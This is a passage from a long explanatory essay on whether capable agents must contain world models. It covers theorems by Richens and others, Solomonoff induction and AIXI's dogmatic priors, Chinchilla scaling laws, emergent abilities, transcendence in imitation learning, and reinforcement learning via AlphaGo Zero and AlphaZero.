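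Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random moves. With goals built from up to 50 repetitions of an event, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 moves to 0.034 for those with 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. These agents planned with an explicit model, so the experiment tests whether the method can recover a model but doesn't show whether other kinds of agent have one.

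### Agents that look only one step ahead

Rao's premise would fail if an agent could do well without any of this knowledge, and in one case it can. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at every goal that its next action settles, even when we can't infer anything about the probabilities from its choices.

Such an agent needs to know only which action is best. If one key opens the lock 90% of the time and another 80%, it should use the first. It should also use the first if the figures are 2% and 1%, so we can't tell from its choice which pair is right. In the extreme case, if all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal, whatever the probabilities are.

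The difference comes from having to compare whole plans. To decide whether to try the lock ten times or look for another entrance, the robot needs to know roughly how often the lock opens, and a ranking of keys isn't enough. A system that organises a month's work needs similar estimates, whereas a thermostat can manage with a ranking of "heat" and "don't heat".

### Agents that randomise or can't see

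Real agents often act partly at random and rarely see everything that matters. Santiago Cifuentes extends the theorem to both cases in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026).

For agents that randomise, the proof requires a failure rate below one half. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between the red and blue buttons gets at least half of the best possible success rate on every either-or goal, without knowing anything about the lock. A robot with a failure rate below one half has to favour the better button when the difference is large enough. The guarantee is still weaker than for agents that don't randomise. With 25 attempts, δ = 0.2 and P = 0.5, Cifuentes's formula gives a largest error of about 0.21, compared with 0.11.

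The extension to partial observation holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. For example, a blindfolded robot that wanders at random will eventually have used its key on the lock as often as the goal requires, so it needs knowledge only at the start, when it chooses a button. Cifuentes notes that such an agent could reach a goal without realising it, and that the result might no longer hold if agents were penalised for being slow. If the goals were about what the agent observes, it could achieve them perfectly without knowing the underlying world. Most real tasks have deadlines and give some sign of success, so this extension offers much less assurance about them than the original theorem does about fully visible worlds.

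Another of Cifuentes's results makes the original theorem easier to apply. The agent only has to handle a choice between two sequences, such as a run of successes at the lock and a run of failures, rather than complicated goals that many different sequences would satisfy.

### Good models of some places and bad models of others

The original theorem assumes that one failure rate holds for every goal up to a certain length. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, show that no failure rate below 1 can hold for goals of every length if the agent is imperfect and its choices depend only on the goal and the current state. Small losses can compound, so an agent that does 99% as well as possible on each of 500 sub-goals would complete the whole sequence less than 1% as often as the best possible agent.

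They therefore test an agent on one event at a time, using goals whose chance of success depends only on the probability of that event. If the agent passes, its implied estimate of that probability must be close to the true value. In one comparison with a horizon of 100, the largest possible error was 0.67%, compared with 5.31% under the original theorem. But the tester must already know the true probability or have a good estimate of it, so the test is better suited to checking an agent than to learning about the world from it.

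An observer can learn much less from an agent's behaviour where the agent performs badly. Lu and colleagues prove that one can always invent a false world in which the same behaviour would count as competent. As with the Manhattan network, an observer can't tell from mistakes alone whether the agent has a wrong model or uses a correct one badly.

Lu and colleagues also ran an agent in a maze with 625 cells, where it planned its routes with a model built from limited experience. When they put a key and a door in places where the agent had passed the test, it fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly ideal route. When they put a pen and some paper in places where it had failed, it wandered and often got stuck in loops. The agent's model was wrong about much of the maze, but this didn't matter for a task that avoided those parts.

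### What the theorems leave open

A wide-ranging, competent agent can't be badly wrong about the effects of its actions in the areas where it succeeds, apart from rare events. This supports part of Rao's first premise but still allows many kinds of alien models.

The agent can encode its model in any way, because the proof uses only the agent's choices. The agent can also be ignorant of anything its goals never depend on. Asimov's robot can work the controls despite its strange belief about the energy converter, because no task there depends on what the converter is.

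Richens and colleagues point out that their method also works on an agent that is competent only by its own standards, meaning that its choices would be nearly ideal if its model were true. The robot's choices on the either-or goals then reveal its model, whether or not that model is correct. If the robot believed that the lock opened 90% of the time, it would press the blue button in cases where red was clearly better, and it would fail more often. So an agent can be coherent with a false model, but it does worse at goals that depend on the part that is wrong.

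The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent can cope with a changed world either. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a sufficiently large set of changes must have learned a causal model, which is a model of what causes what. As Richens and colleagues explain, adapting to such changes requires more knowledge than reaching many goals in one unchanging world. Suppose pressing a switch turns on a lamp and an indicator light together. To turn either on, an agent only needs to know that the switch does both. But if somebody removes the lamp, it matters whether the lamp was powering the indicator or the other way round, and the agent can't tell which from watching them come on together.

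Rao also wanted the model to separate the agent from the world. The theorem provides this only in a weak sense. Its setup already separates actions from states, so the agent has to know how its actions change the world but needn't represent itself as a thing in it.

A fuller self-model becomes useful when other agents resemble it. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. In one example, two copies of an AI must each cooperate or defect. Each copy gains by defecting, whatever the other chooses, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that recognises its own copy can infer that the two will choose alike, and cooperate for that reason. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since neither choice causes the other. Still, an agent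 without a self-model would miss the connection between the choices, and large groups of copied agents are a realistic case. The theorems give no reason to think that a lone robot with a lock needs a self of the kind Rao describes.

### A predictor with unlimited compute

If success requires an accurate model, could enough compute produce one from any starting point? Mathematicians have studied the extreme case, a learner with unlimited compute, in detail. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), collects many of the results.

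In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal method of prediction, now called Solomonoff induction. Suppose some computer program is printing an endless string of 0s and 1s. The predictor starts with all possible programs and gives each one a weight of 2^−L, where L is its length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. It drops any program whose output contradicts the string so far. To predict the next digit, it adds up the weights of the remaining programs that print a 0 next, does the same for those that print a 1, and picks the digit with the larger total.

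When this prediction is wrong, the predictor drops the programs that agreed with it, which held at least half of the remaining weight. Each mistake therefore at least halves the total weight. The total starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 2^−L, where L is now the length of the program that is actually printing the string. So the predictor makes at most L mistakes. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the predictor makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the string continues.

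The weights depend on the programming language, so an odd language gives the predictor odd starting assumptions. In such a language, simple programs might be very long and bizarre ones short. If the true program were a million bits longer, the predictor might make a million more mistakes, but the total would still be finite, and after that it would be right every time. Leike notes that Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run even with terrible choices of language. If the data are partly random, no predictor can avoid mistakes, but this one's probabilities still converge to the true ones if a program can calculate them.

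For pure prediction, then, the effect of an alien starting point fades with enough data. No program can carry out Solomonoff's full calculation, so real systems can at best approximate it. The guarantee also requires the truth to be among the possibilities the predictor considers, a condition that Meulemans and colleagues, among others, call a grain of truth. Solomonoff's predictor considers every computable source, which is about as broad a range as possible. A neural network of a given size can represent far fewer, so it may never reach the truth however much data it gets.

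### A perfect reasoner that stays in the corner

In 2000, Marcus Hutter turned Solomonoff's predictor into an agent called AIXI. AIXI considers every computable environment instead of programs that print strings. An environment is a rule for what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get after each action. AIXI gives each environment a starting weight and updates the weights as evidence comes in. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all the environments, with later rewards counting for less. The value of a plan is this average, on a scale where 0 is the worst possible future and 1 the best.

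In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that odd starting assumptions can persist once the learner has to act. Their main example is a set of starting weights they call the dogmatic prior.

Choose any rule of behaviour that a program can follow, such as staying in the corner of a room. Let ξ be the ordinary weighted mixture of all environments, and let ε be a small number, such as 0.1. The proof then runs as follows:

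1. Invent a "hell" environment, ν, that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows the rule. If the agent ever breaks the rule, ν gives it zero reward forever.
2. Start the agent with the mixture ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. This doesn't exclude anything, because every computable environment still has some weight.
3. While the agent stays in the corner, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no observation can count for one against the other. Their shares of the agent's belief stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε) forever. With ε = 0.1, these are about 91% and 9%.
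4. Leaving the corner has a value of 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ. Averaged over both, its value is at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.09.
5. Staying has the same value under both. If that value is greater than ε, say 0.2, staying is the better choice.

The agent therefore never leaves, even if the room next door would give it the highest possible reward. It would reconsider only if the corner became so unrewarding that it had little to lose.

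More compute would not help, because AIXI already draws every correct conclusion from what it has seen. In the corner, its predictions about the rewards of its own behaviour converge to the truth. Its model is coherent and accurate everywhere it goes, but wrong about what would happen if it acted differently. This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, because the agent would fail almost every goal that required leaving the corner.

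In another of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI earns a reward for each digit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make it follow a rule that gets only a third of the digits right, which is worse than tossing a coin. But if AIXI cares only about the next reward, it learns to predict properly, because threats to its later rewards don't affect it. How well the same reasoner does with the same data therefore depends on how far ahead it plans. The bad prior doesn't stop one-step agents from learning here, and they were also the agents that needed the least knowledge in the theorem about goals.

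A fair objection is that nobody would build an agent with a prior like this. Leike and Hutter agree that the programming languages behind such priors are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. The proof covers the worst case and doesn't show how often real systems get stuck.

The underlying problem is much more ordinary, however. An agent that prefers rewards now to rewards later has a reason to stop experimenting before it has corrected its first impressions. Someone who expects a new restaurant to be slightly worse than their usual one may never try it and find out that it's better. The problem goes away in some cases, such as when the agent keeps returning to every state whatever it does and gradually plans further ahead.

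### Exploration as a repair

The agent in the corner has no reason to try something it expects to be bad. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), Leike, Lattimore and colleagues analyse a simple way to give it one, based on a method that William Thompson proposed in 1933. Their agent keeps the same kind of weights over environments as AIXI, but instead of averaging over them when it acts, it picks one environment at random, with a probability equal to that environment's current weight, and behaves as if that environment were certainly the real one. After a while it picks again.

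In the corner example, the agent picks the hell environment about ten times out of eleven and stays put. The rest of the time it picks some other environment, and sooner or later it will pick one in which leaving looks worthwhile. Any reward it gets after leaving refutes the hell hypothesis, under which the reward would be zero forever.

The agent has to stick with each choice long enough to learn from it. If the good room is fifty steps away, an agent that picked a new environment at every step would probably turn back before it arrived. Leike and colleagues therefore make the agent keep each choice until the rewards still to come count for almost nothing in its plans, and this period gets longer over time.

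They prove that, for every environment in the agent's list, the expected gap between the value of its behaviour and the best possible value shrinks to zero. This holds for any prior that gives the true environment some weight, including the dogmatic one. But the theorem gives no rate, and they think a general rate is probably impossible, so the agent may need longer to perform well than any practical project could wait.

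A more serious limitation is that the theorem compares the agent with the best it could do from where it is now. If the agent has fallen into a trap it can't escape, even the best it can do earns very little reward, and it satisfies the theorem by quickly learning to do that. To show that the agent also loses little reward along the way, Leike and colleagues have to assume that it can recover from its mistakes. With this assumption and some minor ones about how it discounts the future, the total reward it misses grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per step shrinks to zero.

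No method of exploration avoids this trade-off entirely. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, which adds periods of deliberate exploration to an agent like AIXI. It too overcomes a bad prior in the long run, but only by taking actions that the agent itself considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. A chess program can lose a million practice games without doing any real harm, but an agent that runs a power station can't explore so freely and would need a simulator or somebody else's records of what went wrong.

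### What compute can't replace

The results on ideal learners contradict Rao's fourth premise, that scaling can't supply what a system lacks, in one situation and support it in another. If the data contain enough evidence about a pattern, a learner with unlimited compute will find the pattern, however strange its starting assumptions were. Scaling can therefore correct a model that is wrong only because the learner hasn't fully used its data. But if two hypotheses make the same predictions about everything the learner has seen and different predictions about an action it has never tried, no amount of computation can show which is right.

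The evidence doesn't always have to come from the learner's own actions. An agent with reasonable starting assumptions could learn that the next room is safe by reading the reports of people who have been there. The dogmatic agent couldn't, because it believes that only its own disobedience leads to hell, and other people's safe visits don't contradict that belief. A system trained on the internet has many such reports, so the theorems don't imply that it must explore everything for itself, only that it must act, or find someone who has acted, where the reports lack the information it needs or where its own actions might have different effects from other people's. Rao's later complaint, that some of the knowledge an agent needs is not in the historical record, fits these results much better than the original complaint that internet data are dreamlike.

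## What scaling does to a system trained only to predict

Unlike the perfect predictor in the last section, which had unlimited compute, real networks get only as much as somebody will pay for. Researchers have measured fairly precisely how much pretraining improves with more compute.

### The scaling law

A language model's prediction error is the average of −log p over text it hasn't seen, and it falls smoothly as the model and the training data grow. The most widely used formula comes from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained more than 400 models. It is often called the Chinchilla law, after a model they built using their results:

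L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the error, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) explain the three terms in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. A/N^α is the loss from having too few parameters to represent all the patterns in language, and B/D^β is the loss from having seen too little text. Both shrink towards zero as parameters and text increase. E stays constant because language is partly unpredictable. After "I had lunch with my friend", hundreds of names could come next, and no amount of training reveals which one the writer had in mind.

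Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart and found that Hoffmann's team had stopped the fitting procedure too early. Their corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The table applies them to a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of text.

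| | Floor (E) | Cost of limited size | Cost of limited data | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.817 | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 |
| Ten times the parameters | 1.817 | 0.072 | 0.153 | 2.042 |
| Ten times the parameters and data | 1.817 | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.955 |

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the last row uses a hundred times as much as the first. The total error falls by only 8%, but the part above the floor falls by 56%. The model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 12% in the first row and 14% in the last, and the floor corresponds to 16%.

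Model size and the amount of training text also limit each other. With 200 billion tokens, even a model with infinitely many parameters would have an error of 1.970, which is worse than the error in the table's last row. Repeating the text helps only up to a point. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of small models on the same text up to 16 times and found that each further pass did more damage than the one before, especially to larger models.

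The floor is also uncertain. The original fit put it at 1.69, and the difference from the corrected figure is almost as large as the loss remaining above the floor in the last row. A fitted curve also cannot be used to distinguish text that is truly random from text with a pattern that only a far larger network could find.

The rate of improvement seems to depend heavily on the text. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts how fast error falls with more data from two properties of the text alone: how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance between them, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. The predictions closely matched the results of training models on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles.

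### What a lower error implies about abilities

The error is an average over all kinds of text, so a model could gain an important ability with almost no visible change in its error. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model goes from giving the right answer a probability of 1% to giving it 99%. The model has learned to add, but its average error falls by only (ln 99)/10,000, or about 0.0005, compared with the fall of 0.18 in the table.

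Lower prediction error often doesn't bring steady progress on a particular task. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. On the rest, performance got worse, went up and down, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or too little trend to be predictable. Changing the text used to measure error could also reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

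The error is more informative if the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same training data and error have about the same abilities, even if their sizes or designs differ. The two results are compatible. The data and the error together may largely determine a model's abilities, even though nobody can work them out from the error in advance.

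Researchers have learned which abilities come with a given prediction error mostly by studying models trained on human text and code, so their findings may not apply to alien models. If a system were trained on very different data, its error could fall just as smoothly with scale, but it could end up with different abilities. It could also have a low error and an incoherent world model, as the Manhattan networks did.

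### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described as "emergent" those abilities, such as reasoning in several steps, that were absent in small models and appeared abruptly above a certain size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might be an illusion caused by how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts only if all five are right. Steady improvement on each digit can then look like a leap in the score. A model that gets each digit right half the time will score 3%, while one that is right 90% of the time will score 59%, and one that is right 99% of the time will score 95%.

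Better scoring removed some but not all of the jumps. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appeared only once the pretraining error had fallen to a certain level, even when measured with continuous scores. They proposed defining emergence by a model's error instead of its size.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that luck can also cause sudden jumps. They trained hundreds of copies of small transformers that differed only in their random seed, which sets things like the network's starting parameters. They trained the copies to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the copies split into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that hadn't, with few in between. The split remained when the team used a continuous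 score.

Researchers usually train only one model of each size. If a small model happens not to learn an ability and the next larger one happens to learn it, the ability seems to appear suddenly at the larger size, even though the chance of learning it rises gradually. There was also a real threshold much earlier in scaling. Networks with a single layer never learned the general method, however wide they were, while some with three layers did.

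*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the inside of language models at the moment an ability appears. An attention pattern determines which earlier tokens a network draws on when it predicts the next one. The team studied ten copies of each of five models, with 14 to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to continue a list of numbers that had started to repeat. Some of the smallest copies never learned to do this, but all the copies with 160 million parameters or more did, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

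The ability appeared when the network learned to look back to the right place in the list. When the team copied the attention patterns from just after that moment into a version of the network saved just before it, the earlier version could largely do the task. This means the earlier version had mostly lacked the right attention patterns.

A model's overall error can fall smoothly even when it learns to predict individual tokens suddenly. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the error on individual tokens across more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The error on a typical token stayed level, dropped over a short period and then levelled off. These drops happened at different times for different tokens, many early and progressively fewer later, and together they produced the smooth overall curve.

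These findings count against Rao's fourth premise, that scaling only strengthens what a system already has. In these experiments, larger networks trained with the same data and method developed a working part that smaller ones lacked. Copying a list falls far short of agency, and the result doesn't show that scaling will supply every missing part. But anyone who thinks scaling can't supply a particular part needs a specific reason, such as that the data contain no trace of it.

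### Whether human writers set a ceiling

One such reason would apply to every ability. A network that had reached the floor would give each continuation exactly the probability it has in human writing, so its output would be indistinguishable from what people write, and therefore no better. On this view, scaling improves a predictor up to the human level and no further. That would support Rao's fifth premise, that agency levels off near the human level, better than his remark about evolution does.

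Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this in *Transcendence*. Suppose several experts answer the same kinds of questions, and a model reproduces the mixture of their answers perfectly. If the model picks its answers at random in the same proportions, its average result is the average of theirs, so it can't beat the best of them.

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, objects that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Someone can write the line "8,633 = 89 × 97" by choosing two primes and multiplying them, but a model that has seen only "8,633 =" has to find the factors. With large enough primes, nobody can do that in a reasonable time. A scientist writes down the result of an experiment after doing it, and a journalist reports the news after it has happened, but the model has to predict both from the preceding text. It also has to predict,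 token by token, sentences that somebody spent hours polishing.

This is a good answer to the ceiling argument. A perfect imitator is only as good as the text, but the text contains answers that its writers got from the world and couldn't have worked out in advance. Human mistakes are another example, because predicting which mistake a particular person will make requires information about them that they may not have.

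Yudkowsky concluded that the task of predicting text is harder than being a human. Commenters objected that this compares a task with a level of ability, since people also face tasks they could always do better, such as predicting what they will see next. In reply, Yudkowsky endorsed a more modest reading, that training on prediction keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches the human level. Another commenter pointed out that the best possible score on a task is weak evidence of the score a particular network will reach.

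That last point limits the argument considerably. Yudkowsky grants that a GPT model won't factor large numbers. The error on those tokens stays high, so in practice the floor includes whatever is too hard for the network to calculate, as well as what is random. Training also needs partial progress to reward. A rough idea of how an experiment will turn out improves the predictions a little, and a better idea improves them more. But half-knowing how to break a good code may not improve them at all. If predictors surpass humans anywhere, it will probably be in areas where partial knowledge improves predictions.

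*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, from the online resources for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a related argument. It describes an imaginary actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a particular bar will say. She wouldn't get drunk herself, because that would make her worse at telling them apart. Predicting many people is therefore a different task from being one of them. This is a good reason to expect a predictor to be alien, but it doesn't show that the predictor is better than people at anything except predicting them.

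Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws a similar distinction between the job a network is trained to do, which is to predict the next token, and the kind of system it is. People are predictors in the same sense, because they predict what they will sense next, so we can infer very little from the label about what either people or networks can do.

Even a predictor with superhuman knowledge may not use it. If it is given the first half of a beginner's chess game, the best prediction of the rest includes the beginner's blunders, so a better predictor will imitate those blunders more accurately. Its user needs some way to get the best move it can produce instead of the most likely one.

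### A chess model that beat its teachers

Sometimes it's enough to make the model choose its most likely move every time. Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on human games from the chess site Lichess. The training data contained only the written moves and results, with no board, rules or player ratings. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500.

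A setting called temperature controls how a trained model picks from its predictions. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move with its predicted probability. As the temperature approaches 0, it picks the most likely move almost every time. Zhang and colleagues tested each model in 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

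The team calls it transcendence when a model outperforms every source of its training data. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both did this at a temperature of 0.001, reaching ratings of about 1500, but neither did at a temperature of 1. The third model didn't clearly exceed 1500 at any temperature.

Suppose a position has four possible moves, and each player plays the best one 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. A model that copies the players exactly will choose the best move 40% of the time, while one that always takes their most common move will choose it every time. Between these extremes, the usual formula raises each probability to the power of 1/temperature and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the best move's probability is 0.16/(0.16 + 3 × 0.04), or 57%. At 0.1, it is 99.7%.

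In effect, the players vote on each move. Their mistakes are split among three bad moves, so the best move gets the most votes. But if the same trap fools 60% of the players and the other 40% find the best move, the most common move is wrong. A model that copied the players would be right 40% of the time, and lowering its temperature would reduce that to zero. The vote also discards rare insights. If one player in ten sees a brilliant sacrifice and everyone else plays a sensible developing move, the model will never play the sacrifice.

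Zhang and colleagues think this is why the third model failed. A player rated 1000 may be much like a player rated 1500 who makes random slips, but a player rated 1500 differs from one rated 2000 in more than carelessness. Moves in common positions were less varied in the stronger group's games, though the team could measure this only for openings and some endings, because most positions after the opening occur only once. The networks' small size could also have contributed. All three models stopped at about 1500, which may be the limit for a network of this kind without the board as input.

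The gains came mostly from a few positions. The low temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Avoiding a few serious mistakes is especially valuable in long tasks, where small losses compound. Over 100 steps, cutting the risk of a mistake that ends the task from 1% to 0.1% per step raises the chance of finishing from 37% to 90%. An agent could therefore be more reliable than any person without having any ideas that people lack. Zhang and colleagues say their result is of this kind, and that it provides no evidence of solutions an expert couldn't devise.

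### Other ways to do better than every source

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this effect skill denoising and describe two others, skill selection and skill generalization. To test these effects, they invented a world of people and places, then simulated experts who each knew some of the facts about it and were wrong about the rest. They trained language models on what the experts wrote and asked the models to complete facts.

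Denoising requires the experts' errors to be independent. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made their own random errors about the rest, a model that always gave its most likely answer got more than 80% right.

Skill selection works even when people share misconceptions, as long as they write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about cooking 30% of the time, and a chef is the reverse. Over an equal mix of questions, each is right 60% of the time. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject and 20% on the other's, a model that copies the text will be right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the time on both subjects, which beats either person's 60% even at a temperature of 1. If they write equally about both subjects, the model is right 60% of the time. If each writes 80% of the text on the other's subject, it is right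 42% of the time.

For two experts a and b, the condition is that

(rₐ − r_b) × (gₐ − g_b)

must be positive on average over the questions. Here r is how well an expert does on a question and g is that expert's share of the text about it. In the experiments, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew just 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they kept closely to their own subjects. The real internet meets this condition in part. Most text about heart surgery probably comes from people who know something about it, but that is much less true of text about diets.

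In skill generalization, the model answers questions that none of its sources could. If one expert knows who directed a film and another knows where that director was born, a model that combines the two facts can say where the film's director was born. This was much harder, and a model with 1 billion parameters that knew nearly all the single facts got only 34% of such questions right, when simple shortcuts would have got 20%. Its accuracy rose steadily as Abreu and colleagues added more worked examples of such combinations to the training data, up to all 80,000 they had. Rewording the single facts in several ways raised its accuracy to 37%.

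Letting the model write down the intermediate step raised its accuracy to over 60%. It then only had to recall two facts in turn, each of which some expert knew. Preliminary tests had suggested that a larger model would help very little. So the compute used for each answer mattered most here, and adding parameters seemed to be a poor substitute for it.

All of these make better use of what the sources collectively knew. This can make a model much more capable, since nobody has read more than a tiny fraction of what people have written. Abreu and colleagues note that their analysis leaves out skill discovery, where a model finds something that was not in its sources. AlphaZero's new chess ideas were discoveries of this kind, but they came from self-play, not from predicting human games.

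## How training on outcomes turns a predictor into an agent

AlphaZero learned its new chess ideas through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to make attempts and score them. It doesn't require examples of good behaviour.

### Attempt, score and adjustment

Suppose a language model gets a maths problem with a known answer. Training repeats three steps:

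1. The model writes several answers to the problem. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the answers differ.
2. A program scores each answer, for example 1 if the final number is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program adjusts the parameters slightly, so that the tokens in answers with above-average scores become more likely and the tokens in the others become less likely.

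One widely used version, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, measures how far each score r is from the average of its group:

advantage = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If 4 of 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training raises the probability of the right answers and lowers that of the wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

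A simplified example shows why training on outcomes favours behaviour that reaches goals. A model uses method A in 90% of its attempts and method B in the other 10%. Method A works 10% of the time and method B works 50% of the time. After each round, we set each method's probability to its share of the successful attempts. In the first round, 9% of all attempts succeed using A and 5% succeed using B, so B's probability rises from 10% to 5/14, or about 36%. Two more rounds raise it to 74% and then 93%. A model trained to predict the original attempts would keep using B 10% of the time, as often as it appears in them.

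The score applies to the whole attempt, so training also strengthens early steps that help only later, such as working out an intermediate result. If the model makes a mistake halfway, notices it and still gets the right answer, training strengthens the correction too. Pretraining offers little practice at this because the model always continues text that somebody else wrote. In reinforcement learning it has to continue from its own mistakes, and it learns to get around obstacles if it meets them during its attempts.

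### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

For quite some time, programs built like chess engines were stuck at the level of a middling amateur in the board game Go, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games. DeepMind's AlphaGo surpassed them by learning from the games of human experts and then improving by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

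A year later DeepMind dropped the human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, a program whose network starts with random parameters and therefore plays at random. For any position, the network produces a probability p for each move and an estimate v, between −1 and +1, of who will win. Training then goes round a loop:

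- **Search:** The program simulates 1,600 continuations from the current position. It favours moves that the network rates as likely, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves it has rarely tried. The number of simulations that pass through each move gives an improved set of move probabilities, π.
- **Play:** The program chooses moves for both sides according to π until the game ends. The rules then determine the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
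- **Learning:** The training program adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z. It does this by reducing (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small penalty for large parameters.

Search usually finds better moves than the network produces by itself. The network then learns to produce those moves without search, so the next search starts from a better point and finds even better ones.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After three hours it captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, then played new variations of its own more often. It didn't learn ladders, a pattern of repeated captures that people learn near the start, until much later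 in training.

For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within its first day of training. This is unusually direct evidence that predicting experts and winning are different skills, because the two networks differed only in how they were trained.

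A larger version trained for 40 days reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the AlphaGo that beat Lee. A lead of 200 points on this scale means winning about 75% of games. Without search, the larger network was rated 3,055, slightly below the AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. So even after training, much of the program's strength came from the extra computation it did for each move.

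AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then the reigning computer chess champion, after four hours of training. The fully trained program lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, although it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

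### What the games supplied

The four hours are a little misleading, because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were generating games at once. The full chess run took nine hours and 44 million games. It would have taken a single chip about five years, and a person playing ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play that many.

AlphaZero also had a perfect world model from the start. The main thing Silver and colleagues gave it was complete knowledge of the rules, which the search used to simulate what each move would lead to. The program only had to learn which positions were good and which moves were worth considering. The rules also unambiguously determined the result of every finished game.

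Self-play also means that a program always has an opponent of its own strength. A beginner who faces only grandmasters loses every game, so the results don't show which moves were less bad. When a program plays itself, even random play produces a winner and a loser to learn from.

In these conditions, more training took the same method from random play to far beyond the best human players. This contradicts Rao's fifth premise, that agency levels off near the human level, for any activity as closed as a board game. Few jobs have exact rules, allow millions of attempts without consequences, and produce results that can be judged with certainty. The result also doesn't test the premises about data, because AlphaZero didn't have to work out from data how its world behaves.

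### Beating a superhuman Go program

Even with all those advantages, self-play can leave major weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained an opponent solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, by having it play that copy repeatedly.

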